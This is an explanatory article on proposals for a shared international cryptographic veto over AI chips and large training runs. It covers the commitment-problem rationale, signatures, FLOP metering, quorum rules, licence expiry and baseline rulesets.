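# Shared International Control of the Keys to AI Chips and Training Runs

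## What a shared veto over AI chips is

A shared veto over AI chips is a proposed arrangement in which several states each hold a secret key, and the chips that train the most powerful AI systems start a large job only after all of those states have used their keys to approve it. It is meant to let a country that leads in AI make promises that other countries have reason to believe.

Suppose three blocs hold keys. A has the best AI, and B and C trail it. A company in A wants to train a new model on 100,000 chips. It writes a short file describing the job (which chips, how much computation, by what date) and sends it to the three governments. Each government that agrees adds its signature. The company then loads the signed file onto the chips, and every chip checks that all three signatures are there before the job starts. If C has not signed, the job does not start, even though the chips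 are in A's territory, A's company paid for them and A's government signed. Smaller jobs run as before.

### Chips, training runs and signatures

An AI chip is a processor designed for the huge amount of simple arithmetic that AI needs. Operators usually install thousands of these chips together in data centres. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of developing a model that needs the most computation, which makes it the natural place for a permission check.

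Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten thousand times as many as its GPT-2, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The EU's AI Act already imposes extra duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The EU relies on companies' own reports to apply this threshold, and no chip enforces it.

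A chip can enforce something only if the check is in its firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that controls its hardware. The firmware checks a digital signature, as a phone does to reject a software update that did not come from the manufacturer. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A formula combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. A second formula uses the message, the signature and the public key to determine whether the signature is valid. If even one digit of the message changes, the signature is no longer valid, so C's signature on one training run can't be used for another. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

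The chips in the example therefore need to hold only the three public keys. Reading those keys would not help a thief, but if he replaced them with his own, he could sign approvals that the chips would accept. Much of the engineering in these proposals goes into preventing that.

### The promise nobody can rely on

The case for such a lock starts from the difficulty of enforcing promises between states. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two explanations for why states sometimes fight even though they know war will harm them. One is the commitment problem, where a settlement exists that both sides prefer to fighting, but no court or police force can hold them to it and one side will later have good reason to break it.

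The state leading in AI today is not yet dominant, and other states can still hurt it through trade, a race of their own or, in the extreme, force. To keep them cooperative, the leader promises to share the gains from its AI once they arrive. By then, though, the same AI will have made the leader so strong that the others cannot punish it for refusing, and it will do better by keeping the gains. The others can foresee this, so they have little reason to trust the promise, and their best moment to act is before the leader pulls away.

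Fearon's model makes this exact. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and with a higher probability, p₂, in every period after that. The winner of a war takes everything from then on; fighting costs the declining state c, once. Both sides value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. From the second period on, the rising state will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), the largest share that the declining state would still rather concede than fight over. Knowing that, the declining state does better to fight immediately whenever

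δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Some illustrative numbers (not Fearon's) show how much better war can be for the declining state. Let the discount factor δ be 0.9, let the rising state's chance of winning a war go from 50% in the first period to 90% afterwards, and let war reduce each side's payoff by 0.5. An equal split for ever is worth 5 to each side and war now is worth 4.5, so both prefer the split. But the declining state expects to get only 0.05 per period from the second period on. Even if the rising state hands over everything in the first period, accepting is worth only 1.45 in total, so the declining state fights for the 4.5.

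This result does not depend on bad faith. In the model, each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and the rising state may sincerely wish it could bind itself. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an attack. Fearon's historical case is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have given way and Russia would have pushed further. Fearon doubts that this logic caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. Powell (2006) later argued that the several kinds of commitment problem Fearon described share one basic mechanism. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the argument to the period before one state develops AI far beyond human ability.

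How well it transfers depends on how steep the leader's rise would be. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect it could be very steep, because better AI speeds up the development of even better AI, and a state that fell behind might have no practical way to catch up while that growth lasts. If the advantage from AI is modest, or rivals copy it within months, then p₂ is close to p₁ and the leader's promise is no more doubtful than most promises between states.

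### What the veto changes

Fearon's analysis leaves two ways to avoid war, and a shared veto partly uses both. A rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since this removes the others' reason to attack it. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation," in which a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A leading state that accepts the veto also limits its own rise, because each new large training run needs the others' consent.

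The second way out is for the declining state to commit itself to fight later rather than accept the larger demand. Its bargaining power would then not fall, and it would have no reason to strike early. But a threat of war against a much stronger rival is hard to believe. A threat to withhold a signature is easier to believe because carrying it out does much less harm to the state that made it. B and C still lose whatever they would have received from the blocked run, and A can block their runs in return.

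So the veto takes away the leader's ability to proceed alone, but does not make it share anything. A model that A trains with all three signatures still sits in A's data centres, and the chip does not give B or C access to it, money or a say in how A uses it. B and C do have a strong position in the negotiation before the next run. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly, but they expect it to give lagging states leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share. They call it a less explosive variant of "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage.

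Aarne and Petrie consider whether the chips themselves could enforce the sharing. Under such a rule, a chip would not deploy a trained model until it had confirmation that certain other parties had received the model. They think this would be technically difficult without a trusted third party acting as a kind of escrow agent, and that states would more likely enforce sharing by other means.

This bargaining power also creates a commitment problem. B and C may promise to sign once A has shared, then demand more because A still needs their signatures. Their leverage lasts only while A wants another gated run. If A's existing models are enough for dominance and A can keep using them without permission, the veto comes too late. The veto's value therefore depends heavily on whether it covers only training or inference as well.

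### Verification, an off-switch and a veto

Writers on AI chips discuss several kinds of control together, and it is easy to take one for another.

Verification lets other states see what a state's chips have done. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives a detailed design. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the chip's owner keeps a record of each training run. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the records, partly by re-running pieces of the training. Governments also track chips through the supply chain to prevent hidden stockpiles. The design aims to detect, with high probability, a forbidden run from the past few months, but it does not stop a run in progress. An agreement that relies on verification holds because a state that cheats expects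 the others to retaliate, perhaps by dropping the agreement.

An off-switch lets one party stop others. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which a co-processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator periodically renews. If the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. Their example is export control, where a government keeps authority over chips it has allowed out of the country. Such a switch does not make a leader that holds it more credible, because other states come to depend more on the leader's goodwill, which was already in doubt.

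Under a shared veto, each key-holder can stop the gated work of all the others, including the leader's, and any of the others can stop that key-holder's work.

The hardware for all of these could be nearly identical. They would differ in whose public keys the makers put into the chip and what the firmware does with them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which sets out a design for such chips, deliberately leaves open who sets a chip's rules. It could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum (a required number) of states. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as a guard against abuse, that a chip might run with a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips were shut down. If a chip instead needed a licence from every one of those states, each state could shut down everyone's chips on its own.

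Approval by an authority before training is a shared veto only if each state can block the authority's decision. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of mechanisms for international AI agreements, distinguishes monitoring a chip's activity from authorising it beforehand. Of the eight proposals it compares, seven include on-site inspectors and four include approval by an authority before training.

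### How the proposal took shape

Shavit had already listed approval requirements among the rules that his monitoring could support, but inspectors would discover a missing approval only at the next inspection, after the run. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed requiring approval beforehand. Several parties would share control of a metaphorical "start switch" and allocate large amounts of computation through digital "votes" and "vetoes". Makers would modify chips and software so that a workload started only when all the parties had signed it. Rival states were not yet the obvious parties. For a domestic setting, the proposal lists government regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

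They called the idea speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. As a precedent, they pointed to permissive action links, the devices on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to unlock them. These devices show that governments will accept a technical lock on something they value highly. They are weaker evidence that rivals would accept a shared lock, since the people who unlock a nuclear weapon answer to one government.

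Sastry and colleagues argue that multiparty control diffuses power, because no one actor can take a step with enormous consequences for everyone else, but also concentrates it, because each holder of a veto can block a technical advance that all the rest want. They cite cases in which well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto ended up blocking desirable progress, including progress towards the aims of the veto itself. In the example of the three blocs, A can no longer act alone, but a company in a fourth country, whose government holds no key, now needs the consent of three foreign governments for a large run. Adding key-holders protects more states from the leader but also makes deadlock more likely.

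They also worry that a government would need details about a training run to judge it, and that those details may be commercially or personally sensitive. They suggest limiting what is disclosed and looking into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

Control by states became prominent later in 2024, in work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design that puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small security processor. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed on-chip rules set by a multilateral decision process, which could include licences for computations of a certain size. The interim report of the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), specified that a quorum of authorised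 parties, k out of n, would have to sign each firmware update, and named benefit-sharing agreements as one use. The parties in that scheme sign the rules, so a state could block a change to them but would have no say over a particular run that complied with them. In September 2024, Belfield described the more direct form, in which chips begin a frontier training run only after all the parties have approved it cryptographically, and likened this to giving the parties vetoes.

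In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie listed a "mutual veto" among ways to keep AI from upsetting the balance of power. They distinguish two versions. With a blanket veto, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing operating licences. A targeted veto would cover only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments of existing models. The blanket version is simpler to build but much more dangerous once in place. They describe all guarantees of this kind as relatively radical and speculative.

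Nobody has built such a system. Some of the components are in commercial use, including digital signatures and confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. Petrie and colleagues reported work on a flexHEG proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. The memo gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for compelling prototypes of the chips. In April 2026 Ansari found no prototype of multiparty cryptographic control over training runs, and still listed on-chip FLOP counting, including flexHEG designs, among mechanisms without working prototypes.

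## Deciding which computations need permission

Key-holders could apply their veto to the operation of a chip, changes to the ruleset (the rules in a chip's firmware about which computations it will perform), training runs above a set size, or large new deployments of finished models. Their choice determines what C can stop by withholding its signature and how many people outside the dispute would also lose access to computing.

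| Permission covers | A refusal stops | Cost to ordinary users | What key-holders need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation of a chip, through a licence renewed every few weeks or months | All work on that chip | High, since everyone depends on each renewal | Which chips they are licensing and who runs them |
| Changes to the ruleset | The new rules, while runs that the old rules allow continue | Low until the old rules expire | How the new rules would affect every chip |
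| Training runs above a set size | One run | Low, if chips can tell large runs from other work | The size and nature of the run |
| Large new deployments | Wide use of a finished model | Falls on the people who would have used the model | What the model can do and how widely it will run |

The operating licence, Aarne and Petrie's blanket veto, is the simplest to build because the chip needs only a clock or counter and a way to check signatures, and nobody has to work out what it is computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. It rates such licences as easy to add to existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year, but weakly protected against tampering.

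If C refuses to renew A's operating licence, A's chatbots and climate models stop along with its training. A threat to stop all of this is harder to believe than a threat to hold up one run. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the veto to chips used for AI research and development, while chips that serve finished models run under fixed rules that prevent their use for research. C could then halt A's research and leave its services running. But somebody would still have to write rules that separate research from service, and the operating licence was supposed to avoid that difficulty.

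The value of a veto over rule changes depends on the rules already in force. If they allow runs of any size, the veto mainly helps A, which can block any new limit. If they forbid runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, A needs everyone's signature to exceed that limit. Aarne and Petrie describe a restrictive case in which a serious incident leads states to ban all computations above a moderate threshold and then add exceptions for particular kinds of work. Detailed rules are hard to write, however. To apply them entirely by itself, a chip would need a program that decides, from technical information alone, whether any possible computation is dangerous. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is fully feasible, partly because the harm often comes from what people do with the result.

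The example of the three blocs uses a veto on individual training runs. Aarne and Petrie's targeted veto also covers large new deployments, which they have good reason to include. Even if every state obeys the same cap on training, a state with more chips can use them for inference, running AI research assistants that find better algorithms. Bloc A could pull ahead this way without starting any training run that needs permission.

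Al Ramiah and colleagues describe one way to gate deployment, called model locking. The chips encrypt a model's weights during training, so nobody can run the model elsewhere without a decryption key, which several parties could hold jointly. They cite an estimate that making this work would take one to five years of research. Model locking would stop a company in A from releasing the model or a thief from using it, but the company could still run it internally. That is a large gap, because B and C are afraid of A's own use of the model. Deployments also have no clear starting point. An operator can add a few hundred chips to a service every week, and no single addition looks like the large new deployment that needs permission.

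### How a chip could recognise a large run

A single chip in a large training run does the same matrix multiplications as a chip doing something else. In 2023, Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing unrelated scientific work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements lists power draw and network traffic among the signs that could reveal training, but warns that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against cheating.

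Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain why in *Part II* of the flexHEG series. An operator who doesn't mind being caught can keep adjusting a forbidden job until the classifier passes it. Keeping the classifier secret makes this harder for an operator who wants to stay hidden, since each attempt risks exposure. But rival states are unlikely to accept chips that contain a secret classifier written by one of them, so in a shared system the operator will probably know how the classifier works.

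Metering avoids the question of what the chip is doing. Take a run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure Shavit uses for Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose the chips achieve 40% of that on average, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Each chip has then done 10²¹ FLOP. If the key-holders give each of these chips an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP, the run cannot exceed 10²⁶, however the company arranges the work. The allowance also stays correct when chips improve. Chips three times as fast would finish the run in under ten days and then stop, whereas under a licence for one month they would do three times as much.

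The key-holders still have to track how many allowances they issue, because a million chips with the same allowance could together reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The meter also counts all work, not only training, so a chip serving a chatbot at the same rate also uses up its allowance in 29 days. A metered licence is therefore still a veto over all uses of a chip, although FLOP are a better unit for setting the limit.

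To charge only the run itself, the chips have to keep track of which computation went into which data. In Petrie and Aarne's design, all data enters and leaves an AI chip past a guarantee processor, the small security processor that applies the ruleset. It would count like this:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor opens a log with that chip's count at zero.
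2. The count rises as the chip works. The processor could take the number from the chip's performance counters, from the code it executes or, roughly, from its power use.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor sends its whole log along.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the entries is the total computation that could have influenced the data the chip now holds. When this sum reaches the limit, the chip stops unless it has permission to do more.

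Giving each chip its own entry in the log prevents double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each message carried only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the sum is the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

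The log travels with the data, so it stays with the finished model. A chip that loads the weights of a 10²⁶-FLOP model receives a log that is already at the limit. The ruleset would need an exemption for running approved models, or nobody could use them. The key-holders would also have some control over deployment, since they could decide which chips get the exemption.

### Limiting the connections between chips

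Another approach is to prevent chips from forming a large cluster. Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, while chips that run a trained model need to communicate much less. Capping bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between chips, should therefore slow training but leave most inference unaffected. Five of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* restrict bandwidth or latency.

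Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips is becoming less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which Google DeepMind trained models across separate groups of chips using about a hundredth of the bandwidth that earlier methods needed, with comparable performance. They conclude that bandwidth caps make sense only alongside mechanisms that track total computation.

A stricter limit uses encryption. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator first declares which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor then requests permission for its connections from an outside authority, which returns a certificate and the public keys of the approved partners, and can also limit bandwidth or time. The processor creates a key for the data it sends and shares it only with those partners. An unapproved chip could still receive the data but could not read it. Petrie and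 Aarne estimate that this would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, and about 3% for the much faster links between neighbouring chips.

If A, B and C must all sign the certificate, any of them can veto a computation before it starts. This rule also needs no definition of training, because the size of a cluster limits how much it can compute. A closed group of 1,000 chips, working at the rate in the example above, would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Small users would hardly notice such a limit. It would affect large inference services that wanted bigger groups, because a cluster of 100,000 chips that serves customers would need the same signatures as one that trains a model.

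### Runs split up in time or between sites

A company could avoid the limit by training a model to just under 10²⁶ FLOP, saving it, and loading it as "data" for a run that appears to be new. Or it could run several permitted clusters at once and combine their results. Both would show up in the log if the data moved only between guarantee processors, but the data's history is lost once it passes through an ordinary computer or a disk.

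Petrie and Aarne therefore propose to treat everything that enters from outside as suspect. An auditor could inspect the data and sign its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The guarantee processor would admit data whose hash the auditor had signed. Alternatively, the chips could accept only data that had existed for a set time, which the company could show with a hash in an old public record. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the wait is three months. A company that wants 10²⁷ FLOP then has to train in ten stretches with nine waits between them, which adds 27 months to the computing time. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and arrive at 30 months.)

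Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough against clusters that work at the same time, because chips in an ordinary training run cannot wait that long for each other. The delay would be less effective against training methods that need less communication. The chips would also have to admit small amounts of unexplained data, since a chatbot cannot work with a three-month delay on its users' messages. They would log these amounts to keep the total small. The allowance has to be much smaller than a set of model weights, or developers could use it to carry a half-trained model from one run to the next.

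This also burdens honest developers, because a company that wants to train on this month's text has to show it to an auditor or wait. MIRI points out that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread their work over many small ones. Locked chips would counter this better than inspectors with a list of large sites, because logs and cluster certificates do not depend on the size of the building.

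Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. The chips doing this work look much like chips answering customers' questions. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre is busy with inference when all of it is working on one training run. If that run used reinforcement learning, the claim could be literally true.

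A rule that required permission only for training steps would miss most of this work. The log captures more of it, because each attempt used in training comes with the computation count of the chip that made it. But the log records only the computation behind data that a chip sends. If a chip makes a thousand attempts, scores them itself and keeps none, it sends nothing, and its work appears in no other chip's log. Petrie and Aarne mention failed reasoning attempts as a possible exception to their count. The amount of uncounted work could be large where successes are rare. Key-holders could count it by putting a meter on every chip in the approved cluster, including those that only make attempts, but this would also count some unrelated inference toward the run.

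### What an application contains

Suppose the company in A applies for the 10²⁶-FLOP run. Its application lists the chips, the connections between them, the total computation and the end date. B and C will want to know more about the model. Aarne and Petrie list several facts a developer could attest after a run: how much data it used, whether the data included particular types, how many parameters (weights) the model has, how much reinforcement learning was done, and which evaluations the developer ran and when. The company could commit to all of these in its application, and the chips could later confirm that it kept to them.

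The chips can confirm some of these promises much more easily than others. The cluster certificate fixes which chips take part, the log limits the computation, and a clock in the guarantee processor enforces the end date. The number of parameters and the amount of reinforcement learning are harder to confirm, because the guarantee processors need information about what the operations are for. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare every mathematical operation and every transfer of data, which together form a compute graph. The guarantee processor would recompute randomly chosen parts of the results and check that they match the originals.

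If the developer declares the whole graph beforehand, the guarantee processors can check it before the run starts, which suits an application for permission. But some models, including the common "mixture of experts" type, choose which part of the network to use based on the data, so the developer can't list their operations in advance and would have to declare each one as it happens. The key-holders would therefore sign before anyone had checked the full description.

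The volume of declarations is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 10 kilobytes per second for each chip. For 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte per second, or about 2.5 million gigabytes over the 29 days of this run. No single chip could store that much, so the guarantee processors would have to check the graph in pieces and pass on summaries, perhaps each time the company saves a copy of the model.

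The weights, the code and the training data can stay secret throughout, except that the auditor who signs the data hashes would have to see at least a sample of the data. The guarantee processor does its checks inside the enclosure and issues a signed certificate that the run met the agreed conditions. The certificate could show that a model has fewer parameters than the limit, or that it passed a safety evaluation, without giving the number or the score. B and C would still learn from A's application how large its next model will be and roughly when it will be ready.

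Petrie and Aarne compare such a certificate to a zero-knowledge proof backed by hardware. A true zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the secret data and proves a statement about that data, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the developer's equipment. In principle, a company could prove this way that a certain program, run on certain data, produced a certain model.

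In practice, the obstacle is inefficiency. Shavit wrote in 2023 that cryptographic methods for proving such computations correct added a lot of overhead and could not yet scale to the most advanced training. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include some form of cryptographic proof of training, which shows that such proofs are wanted but not that they are ready. A proof about the log would be a far smaller task, because it would only have to show that 100,000 signed counts add up to less than 10²⁶. It would also keep the individual counts secret.

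Even if proving the whole training run took little computation, the proof would show only that the declared computation took place, not that the company did nothing else on other chips. The proof would also rely on any numbers the chips reported, so a false count would make the total wrong even though the proof was valid.

No proof given before the run can show B and C what the model will be able to do, which is what they most need to know. Shavit noted that forecasts based on a run's size did not reliably predict a model's practical abilities. A metered licence would let the key-holders approve the run in stages. They could first sign for 10²⁰ FLOP per chip, a tenth of the total, which the cluster would use in just under three days. The company would then have the partly trained model evaluated before the governments signed for more.

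Aarne and Petrie caution that a fully private check of this kind needs automated evaluations that remain reliable when a developer tries to cheat. They suggest that partly manual sessions could show how a model behaves without revealing its technical details. Each stage would give B and C better information about what they were approving, but also another chance to demand more in return for approval while A waits to use its 100,000 chips.

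## Choosing who must sign and what happens without a signature

How much B or C can demand for its signature depends on whether the chips will work without it. The quorum decides this. It is written k of n, meaning that there are n key-holders and any k of them are enough. Three blocs have three options:

| Signatures needed | Who can give permission | Refusals needed to block | Who can be outvoted |
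|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any bloc alone | 3 | Any one or two blocs |
| 2 of 3 | Any two blocs | 2 | Any one bloc |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | 1 | Nobody |

To get the number of refusals, count the signatures that are left. If b key-holders refuse, n − b can still sign, and the permission fails when this is fewer than k:

n − b < k, so b > n − k

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs n − k votes to block new rules by itself, which is one too few. When 2 of 3 signatures are required, their formula gives one vote, but if only C refuses, A and B can still supply both signatures. The error doesn't damage their argument, but in a treaty it could lead C to believe it had a veto when it didn't.

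States could also hold different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think that even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate for a vote. Suppose A has two votes, B and C have one each, and granting a permission takes three of the four. Blocking one then takes 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 votes, so A can block alone, while B and C must act together. A also needs only one ally to get a permission granted, so this distribution is poor for a system meant to restrain A.

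Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because any state without one has to worry that the others will collude against it. If two of three signatures were enough, states B and C could pass rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in state A, perhaps to force A to share its technology. States might still accept being outvoted if they were unsure which of them it would happen to, but that uncertainty is unlikely when one state is clearly ahead.

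If all three blocs must agree, the least worried government can block a new restriction, and the most worried can block a training run. Aarne and Petrie point out the effect on restrictions, and add that a larger group will take longer to agree and is more likely to include a member with very little concern. They suggest that smaller states could share one key as a bloc, which would give the government of a company based in a fourth country some say without giving every country a veto.

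### Keeping a chip running and starting a large run

If an operating licence needs a signature from only one of the three blocs, the others can't switch off a bloc's chips, which is the protection Aarne and Petrie wanted. But each bloc can then license its own chips, so the other two can no longer stop it by refusing to sign.

A chip could apply different quorums to different work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes licences from any one government, from a majority or from all, as well as separate approvals for particular training runs. The blocs could agree that any one signature is enough for ordinary work but that a run above 10²⁶ FLOP needs all three. C could then hold up A's next model without disrupting A's hospitals. This depends on how well the chips can recognise a large run. If they can't, the same quorum has to cover all work. Requiring all three signatures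 would let any bloc stop another's ordinary work, while accepting any one would let each bloc approve its own large runs.

### Why permissions expire

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, all major states that hold keys must sign any change to the ruleset. Each version has its own expiry date, three months away in their example, and a clock on the chip tracks it. When the date passes, the chip locks unless its owner has installed a newer version or some fraction of the key-holders, such as a majority, has signed an extension.

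The expiry date is there because the owner controls what reaches the chip. If B and C sent A's chips a stop command, A could block it, but A can't forge a renewal that B and C never signed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore treats expiry as the only reliable remote off-switch.

An expiry date also makes owners install new rules they dislike. Aarne and Petrie consider asking owners to prove which version their chips are running and punishing those who fall behind. But an owner could install the new rules, prove it, and then go back to the old ones. If the chips can't go back, a state can still delay its update until everyone else has installed theirs, and for a while it alone can break the new rules. An expiry date doesn't prevent this, but it limits the delay to the time left before the old version expires.

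Aarne and Petrie would start with short lifetimes, perhaps one month, so that users quickly receive fixes for early bugs. Lifetimes could lengthen as the firmware matures and shorten again if AI began to change too fast for the rules to keep up. C can also refuse at each renewal, which gives it twelve chances a year with a one-month lifetime and four with a three-month lifetime.

### Refusing to renew, and renewing in secret

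Suppose the current rules expire on 31 March and renewal requires signatures from states A, B and C. In mid-March, C announces that it won't sign until A gives it access to A's best model. If nobody gives way, every chip in the system locks at the end of the month. C's chips lock too, but if C owns 5% of the world's AI chips and A owns 60%, C can bear the lock much more easily than A can. A state that had secretly freed its chips from the lock could bear it more easily still.

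The majority extension is meant to deal with this. If A and B sign, the old rules continue until the end of June, and C can no longer threaten to stop the chips by refusing to sign. C can still veto changes to the rules, which need all three signatures.

If an extension needs signatures from two of the three blocs, any two blocs can stop it by refusing together. B and C can therefore let the rules lapse unless A meets their demands. They are the two most likely to combine, since both are afraid of A.

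Requiring only one signature for an extension would also prevent this, because the chips would lock only if all three blocs refused to sign. But it would make cheating easy. Suppose that in February, after an accident, all three blocs sign stricter rules. C then secretly signs an extension of the old rules and loads it onto the chips in one of its data centres. Those chips accept the extension because its signature is valid and they cannot detect that newer rules exist.

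For a given number of key-holders, making one of these abuses harder makes the other easier. If an extension takes m of n signatures, a secret extension needs m conspirators, and a hostage-taking needs n − m + 1 key-holders who refuse to sign. The two numbers add up to n + 1. With three blocs the total is four, so the numbers of conspirators and hostage-takers needed can be one and three, two and two, or three and one. Having five key-holders and requiring three signatures would raise both numbers to three, provided the five were independent. If two of the five are close allies of A, the extra key-holders add little.

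Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips sign a statement of which version they are running (remote attestation) and block any return to an earlier one. C would have to produce such a statement for each of its chips. It might claim that two thousand were lost in transit when they are actually running the old rules in a secret data centre.

If chips also need an operating licence, the other states could ask C to show that nobody has licensed the missing chips. This is harder to prove than the existence of a licence, which anyone can confirm by checking the signature. The remedy also conflicts with the protection against being switched off, because if any one state can license a chip, C can license its own missing chips. Each state could also keep its private key inside hardware that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions, but this idea still needs research.

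### Accepting the veto and limiting the damage

Aarne and Petrie also give the argument for keeping the veto. Advanced AI could affect everyone and perhaps threaten human survival, so perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major states. They note that some people might welcome a group's ability to refuse an extension, because the group could use it to obtain a fairer distribution of benefits or higher safety standards.

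If the aim is to make A's promise to share believable, the system is working as intended when B and C jointly refuse. The blocs could spare services unrelated to the dispute by separating research chips from service chips, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. They could also have chips whose rules expire on 31 March fall back to a restrictive baseline ruleset instead of locking.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests two kinds of work that a baseline could always allow. The first is any computation on a small cluster, if the chips can confirm that the cluster is small and has too little external bandwidth to form part of a bigger one. The limit could match the computing power that a terrorist group could get anyway. The second is particular workloads that the authorities have signed as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. Most chips that serve finished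 models might then run on the baseline permanently, and only developers would need a licence.

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. If the baseline covered most uses outside research, they think the chips might not need an extension procedure, because expiry would no longer be a disaster. A state outvoted under a k-of-n rule could also fall back to the baseline instead of accepting rules it opposed. But they doubt a major state would agree to this if it meant being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

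A baseline is hard to correct. It is meant to give owners something that the key-holders can't take away, so the key-holders can't reliably force owners to install a new version. A loophole in the first version may therefore stay open for the life of the chip. The list of approved workloads has a similar problem, since people may discover dangerous uses of a model long after it has been permanently approved. If a single state could add to the list, it could exempt its own work. Aarne and Petrie expect early flexHEG chips to lack a baseline because it is difficult to build, and those chips would simply lock.

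The baseline also determines how much leverage B and C gain from being able to refuse. If it lets A run its best existing model on all its chips, they lose most of that leverage, because A's customers notice nothing when the rules expire and A's AI research assistants can keep looking for better algorithms. If the baseline allows only small clusters, B and C have much more leverage, but a refusal also does much more harm to everyone else. A baseline that kept A's public services running but stopped its research would suit B and C best, though it is unclear whether anyone could write rules that separate the two.

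### Rules that can only loosen

Under a ratchet, the rules on a chip can become more permissive but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie observe that this needs no special mechanism, because if updates never expire, an owner will install only those that allow something new. The chip keeps working under its present rules for as long as it lasts, so nobody can threaten to disable it by withholding a signature. If loosening the rules takes all three signatures, B and C can still refuse to let A exceed the limit.

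The drawback is that owners have no reason to install a correction if researchers discover a new danger or a flaw that lets owners evade the rules. A fixed limit also weakens over time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a tenth, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today.

A ratchet therefore has to start strict, as in Aarne and Petrie's hypothetical ban after a serious incident. They think it might be workable because almost all existing chips would be outside it at first. The locked chips would first go to data centres that run only approved models, and research would move onto them gradually, after a pause.

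Loosening the rules also brings back the commitment problem. Suppose B and C agree to raise the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and A promises to share the models it trains under the new limit. Once A has installed the update, B and C can't lower the limit again, and A has no more reason to keep its promise than it had before there was a lock. If B and C instead approve a single run, the limit stays at 10²⁶ FLOP and A needs their approval again for the next one.

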